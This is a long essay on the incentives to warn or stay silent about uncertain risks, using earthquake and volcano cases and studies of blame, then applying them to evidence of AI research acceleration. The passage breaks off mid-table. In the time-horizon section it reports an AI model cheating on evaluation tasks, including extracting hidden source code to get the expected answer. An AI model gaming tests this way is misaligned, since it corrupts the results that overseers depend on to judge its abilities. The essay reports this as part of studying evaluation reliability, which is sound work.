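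Setting thresholds also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019), in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, argue that this is a political decision, that politicians often fail to make it, and that nobody had made it for the L'Aquila area. The argument holds up well, even though Dolce was one of the six acquitted experts and has an obvious interest in holding politicians responsible. Scientists cannot follow a threshold that doesn't exist, and without one, the public and the courts will each set their own after the disaster.

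Separating science from decisions can also go too far. After the first verdict, INGV's president, Stefano Gresta, said scientists' role must be "exclusively limited to our results and interpretations", according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* Scientists who follow this advice too strictly could give an official a correct probability and then stay silent when he tells the public there is no danger. Jones's view that scientists share responsibility for communication seems better.

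The expert panel would not have solved this problem either, because it would report directly to the head of Civil Protection, who in 2009 wanted a media operation. Regular publication is a stronger safeguard, because an official will find it harder to claim there is no danger when anyone can look up the probability.

### Whether the trial made officials over-warn

Three months after the first verdict, officials in Garfagnana, an earthquake-prone part of Tuscany, responded very differently to a swarm. The area had felt tremors for a week. At 9 p.m. on 31 January 2013, the Civil Protection Department warned the mayor of Castelnuovo that strong tremors might be coming, according to barganews (2013). At 10:19 p.m. the mayor tweeted advice to "sleep away from home", and then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes later, the mayor of nearby Barga invited people in tall or unsafe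 buildings to leave.

Across the area, local authorities advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or in schools used as shelters, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. There was no earthquake. Civil Protection later stressed that the mayors had made the decision to evacuate.

The next day Franco Gabrielli, then the head of Civil Protection, blamed "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, told the BBC that scientists were protecting themselves. If the risk was between zero and 40%, she said, they would now report 40% even if they believed it was closer to zero. If scientists did this, mayors could no longer use the reported risk to tell a dangerous week from an ordinary one.

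But Gabrielli and Maffini worked for a department whose former deputy head had just been sentenced to prison, so they had a reason to blame the court. Gresta agreed that the convictions had affected scientists, but he thought something had also gone wrong when the scientists' assessment was passed down to local decision-makers.

A similar false alarm had happened in the same area long before the trial. On 23 January 1985, television news broadcast a warning of possible strong tremors, and residents left their homes. No earthquake came, and people accused Civil Protection of causing unnecessary alarm (Blitz Quotidiano, 2013). The BBC's statement that local people had "never panicked like this before" is therefore doubtful, and the 2013 evacuation is weak evidence that the trial caused over-warning. The trial probably contributed, given the timing and what Gresta said, but experiments can isolate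 the effect of blame better than a single evacuation in Tuscany can.

It's also unclear whether the evacuation was a mistake. Anne Thornley-Bennett, who left her home in Barga with her family, told the BBC that the people who went did not really mind and that her children had a wonderful time. For them, a fairly small probability of an earthquake would have justified leaving. Moving hospital patients would require a much higher probability, because it is far more disruptive and risky. The mayors of Garfagnana told people to leave and De Bernardinis told people they were safe, but neither gave residents a probability to weigh against the inconvenience of a night outdoors.

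### A third error

False reassurance is a statement that there is no danger when the evidence does not support that claim. Unlike a false alarm or a miss, it is wrong because it lacks that support, whatever happens afterwards.

| | Event follows | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Silence | Miss | Correct silence |
| "There is no danger" | False reassurance, with precautions abandoned | False reassurance that nobody notices |

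When the probability of an event is 1%, 99 out of 100 denials will appear correct. The officials who issue them may even get credit for preventing panic, so they will rarely learn from experience to stop. When the event does happen, a denial can do more harm than silence. If officials had said nothing in L'Aquila, the Vittorini family might well have gone outside.

The appeal judges convicted only the man who had publicly denied the danger. Nobody went on trial for failing to sound an alarm. The case suggests that a holder who fears blame should not assume reassuring people is the safe choice, though one Italian case is a weak guide to how courts elsewhere would treat an AI company.

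Someone with evidence about AI acceleration can easily face the same kind of yes-or-no question, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said in August that it had not. Unlike De Bernardinis's claim, this was true, but someone who heard only that could have concluded that little had changed. Anyone answering such a question should also give the estimate and say how much it has risen.

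The researchers who know the evidence should also see the public statement before it goes out, and they should publicly correct any spokesperson who turns "we can't tell yet" into "there is nothing to worry about". This matters most when other people are already taking precautions. If a regulator is hiring inspectors in case AI progress speeds up, a laboratory that can't rule out acceleration may reasonably decide its evidence is too weak to justify a warning, but it should not tell the regulator that the inspectors are unnecessary.

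## How fear of blame distorts the decision to warn

People whose warnings prove false may face ridicule, lose influence or even receive threats. The credibility terms K and M cover part of this, because a discredited person's next warning does less good. But people may also stay silent to protect themselves, even when a warning would do more good than harm for everyone else. Experiments suggest that people are most reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters, which are often the ones most worth warning about.

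### Willingness to warn under one's own name

*Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. The virus would kill millions of people without a vaccine. Participants could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half would have to warn publicly, and the other half could warn anonymously. The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

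On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. The warning was clearly worth giving, because if the virus would have killed two million people, the vaccine would have cost about $100,000 on average for each life saved. Fear of blame reduced people's willingness to warn but didn't eliminate it, since even the public group was slightly more willing than not.

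In another study, 539 Americans imagined they were about to warn of a storm. Some were told it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but a warning about the unlikely storm will look wrong 99 times out of 100. Participants said how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

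In a further study, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences were asked to imagine warning the public and the government about two risks from advanced AI, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but less severe. They worried more about criticism for raising the unlikely one, though both were supposed to be equally important to prepare for.

| Participants | Average rating of | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, milder risk |
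|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 Americans | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Chinese participants were even more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or not. Caviola and colleagues also asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The officials leaned more towards anonymity when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The averages were 3.87 and 4.14 respectively on a five-point scale, where lower scores evidently meant a stronger preference for anonymity. Both averages are well above the midpoint, so most of these officials would probably have signed the article in either case.

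Most of these studies measured hypothetical choices, which may predict real behaviour as poorly here as they do for hurricanes. AI researchers might be more reluctant to give a real warning because they could lose their jobs. But someone who believed that millions of people were in danger might feel a stronger duty to speak than someone filling in a questionnaire.

### Why a failed warning looks like a bad decision

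People have some reason to expect blame. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what was known at the time. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the threat did not materialise. Judges and lawyers showed the same bias, although their work often requires them to assess what someone could reasonably have known when they acted.

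An audience that can't see the evidence may reasonably treat a false alarm as a sign of poor judgement, but it is a very weak sign if the warning gave a low probability. Suppose a warner is equally likely to be a careful expert, whose 5% estimates are accurate, or an alarmist, who says 5% when there is no danger. Nothing happens after 95% of the expert's warnings and all of the alarmist's. After one false alarm, the probability that the warner is an alarmist should rise only from 50% to about 51%. If the warning had given a 90% chance instead, that probability should rise to about 91%.

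Someone who warns of a 5% risk therefore deserves almost no blame if the event doesn't happen. Yet people seem most afraid of giving this kind of warning, because it will almost certainly turn out to be a false alarm.

### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

In July 1975 earthquakes became more frequent under La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. A year later the volcano exploded, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Beauducel (2008) recounts that Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a geophysics institute in Paris, then announced that the population faced no risk, and left the island.

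Other scientists were worried. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) describes how their advice changed that August. On the 10th, a volcanologist named Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which made the overall chance of a large eruption 12.5%. Within days, scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested that magma was rising. By the 15th, the prefect, the French government's representative, had ordered about 73,600 people to leave. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

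The volcano exploded 26 times, but the large eruption did not happen and nobody died. The glass thought to be fresh was from an eruption in 1530. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about $342 million, or $4,600 per evacuee, excluding livestock and uninsured belongings.

Tazieff had been right that there would be no disaster, but his institute dismissed him as head of its observatories in October, after a public conflict with its director, Claude Allègre. That conflict may have mattered more to the dismissal than his forecast did. In November, an international committee of scientists endorsed the August evacuation.

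Later analysis supports the committee's view. Hincks and colleagues estimated that, on the evidence available at the end of August, there was about a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption. Tazieff's claim that there was no risk was therefore false reassurance, even though no disaster followed. The evacuation was defensible even at Tomblin's estimate of 12.5%. At that probability, if a large eruption would have killed one in ten of the evacuees, the evacuation cost about $370,000 per life saved on average.

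Many residents were less forgiving than the committee. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that some still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and that many believe the authorities exaggerated the risk for political reasons. Before the crisis, the authorities had planned to move banana exports from Basse-Terre, the capital, to the larger port of Pointe-à-Pitre. The evacuation reinforced that plan and badly damaged Basse-Terre's economy. Its people felt abandoned, and distrust of scientists persisted for decades.

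### The notice at Mammoth Lakes

In California, a much milder warning made people angrier at the scientists themselves. In May 1982, residents of the ski town of Mammoth Lakes learned from a newspaper that the US Geological Survey was about to issue a notice of a possible volcanic hazard. Local officials also found out this way, because of delays in communication between the state and federal governments. Earthquakes had shaken the area, and part of the nearby Long Valley caldera, a huge collapsed crater, had risen 25 centimetres. The notice was the lowest of the Survey's three warning levels. It called for closer monitoring and basic preparations, and did not predict an eruption.

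When no eruption came, people left threatening messages in the scientists' cars, and hotels and restaurants put up signs saying geologists were not welcome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022). Locals called the US Geological Survey the "United States Guessing Survey". An estate agent told David Hill, the scientist in charge of monitoring, that somebody would put a bomb in his car. Dozens of businesses reportedly closed, and estate agents claimed property sales had fallen by as much as half.

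Residents were probably right that the notice hurt them, though some of these losses may be exaggerated and the earthquakes alone would have put some visitors off. *The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts* (2021) compares house prices and business activity around three American volcanoes with those in tourist areas without a volcano. Even low-level alerts had short-term effects, with the largest negative ones around Long Valley in 1982–83 and 1991–97, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (2021).

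In 1984 the Survey replaced its three levels with a choice between a warning and no warning, and lifted the notice. Earthquakes had become much less frequent by then, so local anger may not have prompted the change. Many residents thought the Survey had changed its mind about the danger. But Roy Bailey, one of its geophysicists, said that "the geology hasn't really changed", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*. A two-level system makes mild concern harder to express, because anything short of a full warning looks like an all-clear.

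### The map of Armero

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. In March 1985 John Tomblin, apparently the volcanologist who had advised on Guadeloupe, inspected it for the United Nations. According to the National Academies, he concluded that its earthquakes and gas plumes could mean an eruption, and recommended monitoring equipment, a risk map and an emergency plan.

On 7 October 1985, geologists gave officials a hazard map of Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz volcano, and a newspaper published it a few days later. The map showed that mudflows could reach the valley where the town of Armero lay, as the USGS explains in *Nevado del Ruiz Volcano*. The Associated Press' *Scientists Contend Disaster Warning Often Is Ignored* (1989) reports that officials ordered no evacuation because they were unwilling to act on uncertain information and risk a false alarm. On 13 November, a modest eruption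 melted part of the volcano's ice, and the resulting mudflows killed about 23,000 people. The authorities had planned to review Armero's emergency plan two days later.

Survivors complained that nobody had warned them, even though the map had appeared in a newspaper. The geologists could at least prove that they had warned officials. But the paper *Volcanic hazards and public response* cautions scientists against putting most of the blame on officials and journalists. Volcanoes give ambiguous signals, many people struggle with uncertainty, and scientists also make mistakes.

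### What makes people blame a false alarm or a miss

A missed warning usually does far more harm than a false alarm, but a false alarm can provoke as much anger. In Mammoth Lakes, everyone who lost money could complain, and nobody could point to a person the notice had saved. A missed warning like the one at Armero attracts more blame when the dead can be identified and a document shows that someone knew of the danger. If the harm is gradual or hard to trace, as it might be with AI acceleration, a missed warning may have no visible victims for years.

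People also seem to resent a false alarm more when they suffer the consequences of someone else's decision. In Guadeloupe, residents lost their homes for months on the orders of an official representing Paris. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, points out that people whose interests a warning threatens have a reason to attack the messenger. If METR's warning led a government to halt a laboratory's training runs, the laboratory and its investors would have that reason. A laboratory that paused its own work after a false alarm would mostly have harmed itself, so outsiders would have less reason to be angry.

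Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, since they would share the blame for a false alarm. People were also more willing when there was objective evidence for the threat. For example, few people would blame someone for warning about an asteroid that was visible in the sky but then missed. Evidence about AI acceleration is seldom so clear, and someone with private evidence is often the first to warn.

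The professional consequences of these two false alarms were milder than the public anger suggests. Hill stayed at the Geological Survey, and relations with Mammoth Lakes improved after he spent years repairing them. If the Tomblin at Ruiz was the same man who had been at Guadeloupe, the United Nations still trusted his judgement nine years after Guadeloupe. Three famous cases can't show what usually happens, but they suggest that other specialists may forgive a reasonable false alarm long before the public does. A holder who mainly needs specialists to listen may therefore be too afraid of the public's reaction.

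### When nobody can discover the silence

Secrecy makes the incentive to stay silent much stronger. Everyone can see a false alarm, but when a holder of secret information stays silent about a real threat, people can blame it only if they find out what it knew.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model a similar problem. An expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about whether the expert was right, so the expert's reputation stays the same. The risky option succeeds or fails in public. If success would raise the expert's reputation by G and failure would lower it by L, an expert who cares only about reputation recommends the risky option when its probability of success is above

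L / (G + L)

If an expert would lose three times as much from failure as they would gain from success, the threshold is 75%. If a famous expert would lose nine times as much as they would gain, it rises to 90%. Lukyanov and Vlasova find that experts become more cautious as their reputation grows, provided that the penalty for failure grows enough relative to the reward for success. They also show that a bonus for success lowers the threshold. In the first example, a bonus worth twice the original gain would lower it from 75% to 50%.

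A public warning resembles the risky option, and secret silence resembles the safe one. The comparison is imperfect because silence about a real threat can still come to light. To include that possibility, suppose a holder cares only about its own reputation, and so ignores the benefit of a warning and the cost of acting on it. In the earlier formula, it should then warn when

p > K / (K + M)

Suppose someone with private evidence of a danger expects 10 units of blame for a false alarm (K = 10) and 40 for a missed warning (M = 40). To minimize expected blame, the holder should warn when the probability of the danger is above 20%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will learn what the holder knew, the expected blame for a miss falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 71%. Even if people would punish a cover-up three times as severely as an ordinary miss, the threshold would be 45%. If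 no one could ever find out, the holder should warn only when certain of the danger.

Holders care about more than their reputations, so their real thresholds for warning should be lower than reputation alone would imply. Secrets at AI companies are also not very safe. Employees leave, courts can demand documents, and METR was examining Anthropic's internal data within months of the company's August report. Anthropic's plan to admit more outside evaluators makes it more likely that someone would find out if the company later withheld a warning, which gives it a stronger reason to warn.

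Individual employees face a harsher version of the problem. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal paper about the Large Hadron Collider, considers a physicist who privately doubts the collider's safety. Such a physicist might fear for their career, and would have no reason to risk it if they expected a public objection to change nothing. An employee who doubts an AI laboratory's account of its own progress may reason the same way. In the collider's case, the paper finds no sign that the machine was anywhere near as dangerous as such a physicist might suspect.

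Fear of blame can also make the warnings people do give less useful. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) models an expert who can state the condition under which an action is a good idea. Stating the condition makes the advice more accurate, but it also lets the audience learn whether the expert is competent. An expert who would be hurt much more by a loss of reputation than helped by an equal gain prefers to leave the condition out. Someone with the same fear might warn that AI progress "could speed up soon" without naming the test result that would show whether this was happening.

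### Letting people warn anonymously

Caviola and colleagues propose anonymous warning systems for experts. Their virus study supports the idea, but its participants knew that decision-makers would take an anonymous warning seriously. A real minister might not, because an unnamed person has no track record to check and faces no consequences for a careless or malicious alarm. The minister also can't tell whether the person has a grudge or a financial interest in a rival company.

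Whether anonymity is worth this loss depends on how probable the threat is. Suppose, with B = 100, C = 5 and M = 0 as before, that the audience acts on half of signed warnings but only a fifth of anonymous ones. Someone who signs a false alarm loses 10, while an anonymous warner loses nothing. Warning anonymously is then the best choice when the threat's probability is between 5% and about 29%, and signing is better above that. So anonymity helps most with the unlikely threats that people are most afraid to mention. A false anonymous alarm would probably make audiences distrust the next anonymous warning, which would narrow this range.

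A trusted intermediary could reduce the loss of accountability by checking the warner's identity, expertise and evidence, and publishing everything except the name, including any conflicts of interest. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) examines a related compromise in which experts sign their reports and an outside auditor can disclose what biases exist in the group without revealing who has them. Readers then know how cautious to be about the group, but not which expert to discount.

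If only 15 people in an AI laboratory have seen a set of results, managers can probably guess who reported them, even if the report was anonymous. An intermediary might have to leave out the most convincing details to protect the source, which would make the warning even easier to dismiss.

### Asking everyone, or warning together

A laboratory could ask its researchers every month how likely they think it is that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Nobody would then have to volunteer an alarm, and a researcher who answered "10%" would only be doing their job. A researcher who wanted to hide a concern would have to give a false answer in writing, which is harder to excuse later than saying nothing.

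Routine can also make a warning easier to end. The USGS later adopted a colour code for Long Valley in which each alert expired automatically, so no scientist had to announce that the alarm had been a mistake. A yellow alert ended 14 days after activity fell below its threshold, and an orange one dropped to yellow after seven.

People who must answer the same question every month may start to copy last month's answer. Those who fear blame for a missed warning may exaggerate. After the L'Aquila trial, the Italian civil protection spokesperson accused scientists of doing this. A required answer may also be unhelpful, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report shows.

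Joint warnings spread the blame, and one warning can lead to others. In a simulation by Caviola and colleagues, people who thought a risk was especially likely, or who minded blame less, warned first and made it easier for others to follow. This could break a harmful silence. It also means the first person to warn will often be the one with the most extreme estimate, and those who follow may sign without having any new evidence. If ten evaluators have all read the same internal report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be.

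A group also takes time to agree on a warning, and may settle on a statement too vague to be wrong. If the evidence is confidential, potential signatories may not be able to see it. The person holding the evidence should therefore seek one or two others who can check it, and should not delay an urgent warning to collect more names.

### Writing the reasons down first

A record made before the outcome protects people from outcome bias, because it shows what they knew and why they acted. Guadeloupe had no such record, so Hincks and colleagues gathered seven volcanologists for two days in 2007 to reconstruct the evidence. The group estimated how strongly each sign pointed to rising magma, and combined the estimates in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and signs with a probability for each connection. They used only observations available in 1976, but admitted that, 31 years later,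 they could not fully return to what scientists understood at the time or keep hindsight out entirely. Komorowski and colleagues recommend a structured, transparent process of this kind during future crises.

The record needs to include the estimated probability, the main evidence for and against, and the reason for warning or waiting. A laboratory that keeps the record private could release it only when it makes the laboratory look good. The laboratory should instead deposit a sealed copy with a regulator or an outside evaluator, who could open it after an agreed period whether or not the holder had warned. A decision to stay silent would then no longer be secret, and in the example above, the threshold for a holder who cares only about reputation would fall from 71% back to 20%.

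People write less candidly in a record they expect others to read. A laboratory's lawyers may worry that a note giving a 15% chance of acceleration will look damning in court if acceleration follows, and advise staff not to write it. People can also use a record to avoid blame without reducing the danger. The map of Armero proved that the geologists had warned officials, but no one left the valley because of it.

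## How to test evidence of AI acceleration before warning

A record of why someone warned or stayed silent is only as good as the evidence behind the decision. Evidence of AI acceleration comes mostly from tests of models' abilities, laboratories' measurements of their own work, and researchers' impressions of how much faster they now work. Any of these can suggest acceleration when the pace of AI progress hasn't changed. Anyone who holds such evidence needs to know how each kind can mislead, and how much to believe it when several kinds agree.

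### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If horizons start to double more quickly, progress may have sped up.

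One of the time-horizon measure's main developers warned in a January note that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). People also often mistake a time horizon for the length of time a model can work independently.

A test result can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

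| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The top and bottom figures differ by a factor of at least 24, though they describe the same model doing the same tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable for judging one model, but someone testing for acceleration can't rely on the long-term trend, because they are trying to find out whether it has changed.

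Mistakes in the analysis can also make progress seem to accelerate. In March, METR (2026) described an error that had made all its curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but changed those of earlier models less. Because the error had inflated the newest horizons most, it exaggerated how much progress was speeding up. If it had inflated every horizon by the same percentage, the doubling time would still have been right.

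A few tasks can shift the estimate even more. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR thinks the high scores were probably legitimate. METR also found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the curve used to estimate it would have become steeper. The longest tasks are a further weakness because, as of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

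Suppose horizons appear to rise sixfold in nine months, roughly as they did after METR first published the measure. They then double every 3.5 months. If the last horizon is really 20% lower, the doubling time is 4 months, and if it is 40% lower, 4.9 months. The larger error would make progress look 1.4 times as fast as it was, which is as large as the entire speed-up that remained in Toby Ord's reading of the Anthropic data. The same error would hardly affect a trend measured over several years. An acceleration that depends on the last two or three models is therefore much weaker evidence than a long trend.

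### What laboratories measure about themselves

The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research comes from the company's automation index. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

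Using a separate model prevents Claude from grading its own notes, but the two models may well make the same mistakes. If both overrate how much Claude contributed to a task, rating more tasks won't correct the error. People could re-rate a random sample of the tasks to estimate the size of the error.

Even an accurate index would not measure pace. Suppose shares of tasks are also shares of working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35. But Mint reports that Claude leads or closely collaborates on more than 90% of the work. If collaboration also halved the time needed for the other 64%, the speed-up would be about 2.4. The same index reading is therefore consistent with a speed-up well below Anthropic's threshold of 2 or one above it.

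Anthropic could report a steep rise in automation without reporting a doubling of pace because the index measures who does the work, while the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI concerns how quickly the work produces better models. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross that threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

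Other internal figures have the same limitation. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. These figures show that researchers use AI far more than they did. But the eightfold rise in merged code does not mean that progress rose eightfold, because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review became the bottleneck when people at Anthropic could not keep up with the code Claude wrote.

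In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is closer to a measure of output, but OpenAI set the goal and did the measurements that showed it was met.

### How much faster researchers feel

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up may be wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so the size of the effect is out of date, but the finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work may well still hold.

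Later surveys report larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report that staff using Mythos Preview put theirs at about 4 times. They think the 4x figure is very likely too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and says it is unclear what "4x" means or how much the company believes it. It still considers careful staff surveys one of the best ways to measure acceleration from models that the public cannot use.

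A survey can also understate what AI can do. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. The form also described the abilities in question as ones that "we don't expect to see".

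Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those who had given the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no".

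Enthusiasm for AI may push one survey's results up while leading questions push another's down, so a holder can't correct for such errors by discounting every survey. It would do better to ask respondents for a percentage, use neutral wording, and follow up with everyone or no one.

### What outsiders can see

Revenue is harder to fake than a test score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calls it his favourite benchmark, because companies presumably pay more for AI that does more for them. He calculates that combined revenue at leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

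That looks like acceleration, but Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company does. For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Revenue also measures how much customers want AI, which can rise for years after a model becomes good enough to be useful.

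Outsiders can also rate how automated AI research is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated how far current AI automates each. The list comes from published literature and brainstorming, so it can't replace a laboratory's own records. But if Epoch AI rated a task as barely automated and a laboratory said that its models led it, an evaluator would know to check that claim first.

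### Whether faster research feeds on itself

AI could help researchers a great deal without setting off a continuing acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it occurs when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

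- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes from a given growth in research effort (efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach the same ability)
- the proportional gain in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests
- the number of points that models gain from a given proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency

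Cunningham and colleagues put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

The estimated productivity gain per point is based on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had no effect on researchers' productivity at the start and multiplied it by 4 at the end, the gain is about 9% per point. If AI instead multiplied productivity by 1.4 to 2 at the end, the range from METR's survey, the gain would be only 2 to 4% per point. For the gain to average 15%, AI would need to have made researchers more than nine times as productive.

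That is fairly good evidence that the whole period was not one of self-sustaining acceleration. It's much weaker evidence about the present, because an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would average 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. Two of them, both at METR, wrote in a July note on the paper that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

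The result also doesn't contradict METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. AI can double the pace and keep it there without raising it further, so a holder who finds no self-sustaining acceleration should not report that there is no acceleration at all.

Early gains might not last, for several reasons. Better algorithms may need more computing power to be of much use, and experiments need it too. Models may improve quickly at tasks that software can check automatically while making little progress on messier ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI agents attempting research on their own, which found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in doing it. But they also report an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

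In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows once those branches are bare. For the first few months, an evaluator who only counted apples could not tell this robot from one that could climb to the higher branches.

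### How much several indicators are worth together

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the threat is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat is not real. To use the ratio, the holder of the evidence converts the starting probability of the threat into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

Independent indicators can together make acceleration more likely than not, even when each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability of acceleration, or odds of 1 to 19. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, or 17%. A second independent indicator of the same strength raises them to 16 to 19, or 46%, and a third raises them to 64 to 19, or 77%.

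The starting 5% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. After the same three indicators, someone who started at 1% would reach only 39%, while someone who started at 20% would reach 94%. Two honest specialists can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to warn.

The likelihood ratios are guesses too. Estimating one requires asking how often the same reading would appear without acceleration, which people tend to skip. Staff will hand more routine work to a better model whether or not research as a whole gets faster, so Anthropic's index would probably rise either way. If it would rise in 90% of real accelerations and 60% of other periods, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a rise should move a 5% estimate of the probability of acceleration to about 7%.

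Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent. Indicators from one laboratory often are not, because a single event can move them all. When Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos, the company's test scores, the speed-up that staff reported and the share of work that Claude led could all have risen. If Mythos was a one-off jump, multiplying the ratios for these three indicators would count the same jump three times.

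Suppose each indicator always rises when acceleration is real and rises 25% of the time when it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 4, as before. Suppose also that a one-off jump, which pushes up every indicator at once, accounts for 10 of those 25 percentage points.

| Indicators that have risen | Probability if independent | Probability if one jump could move them all |
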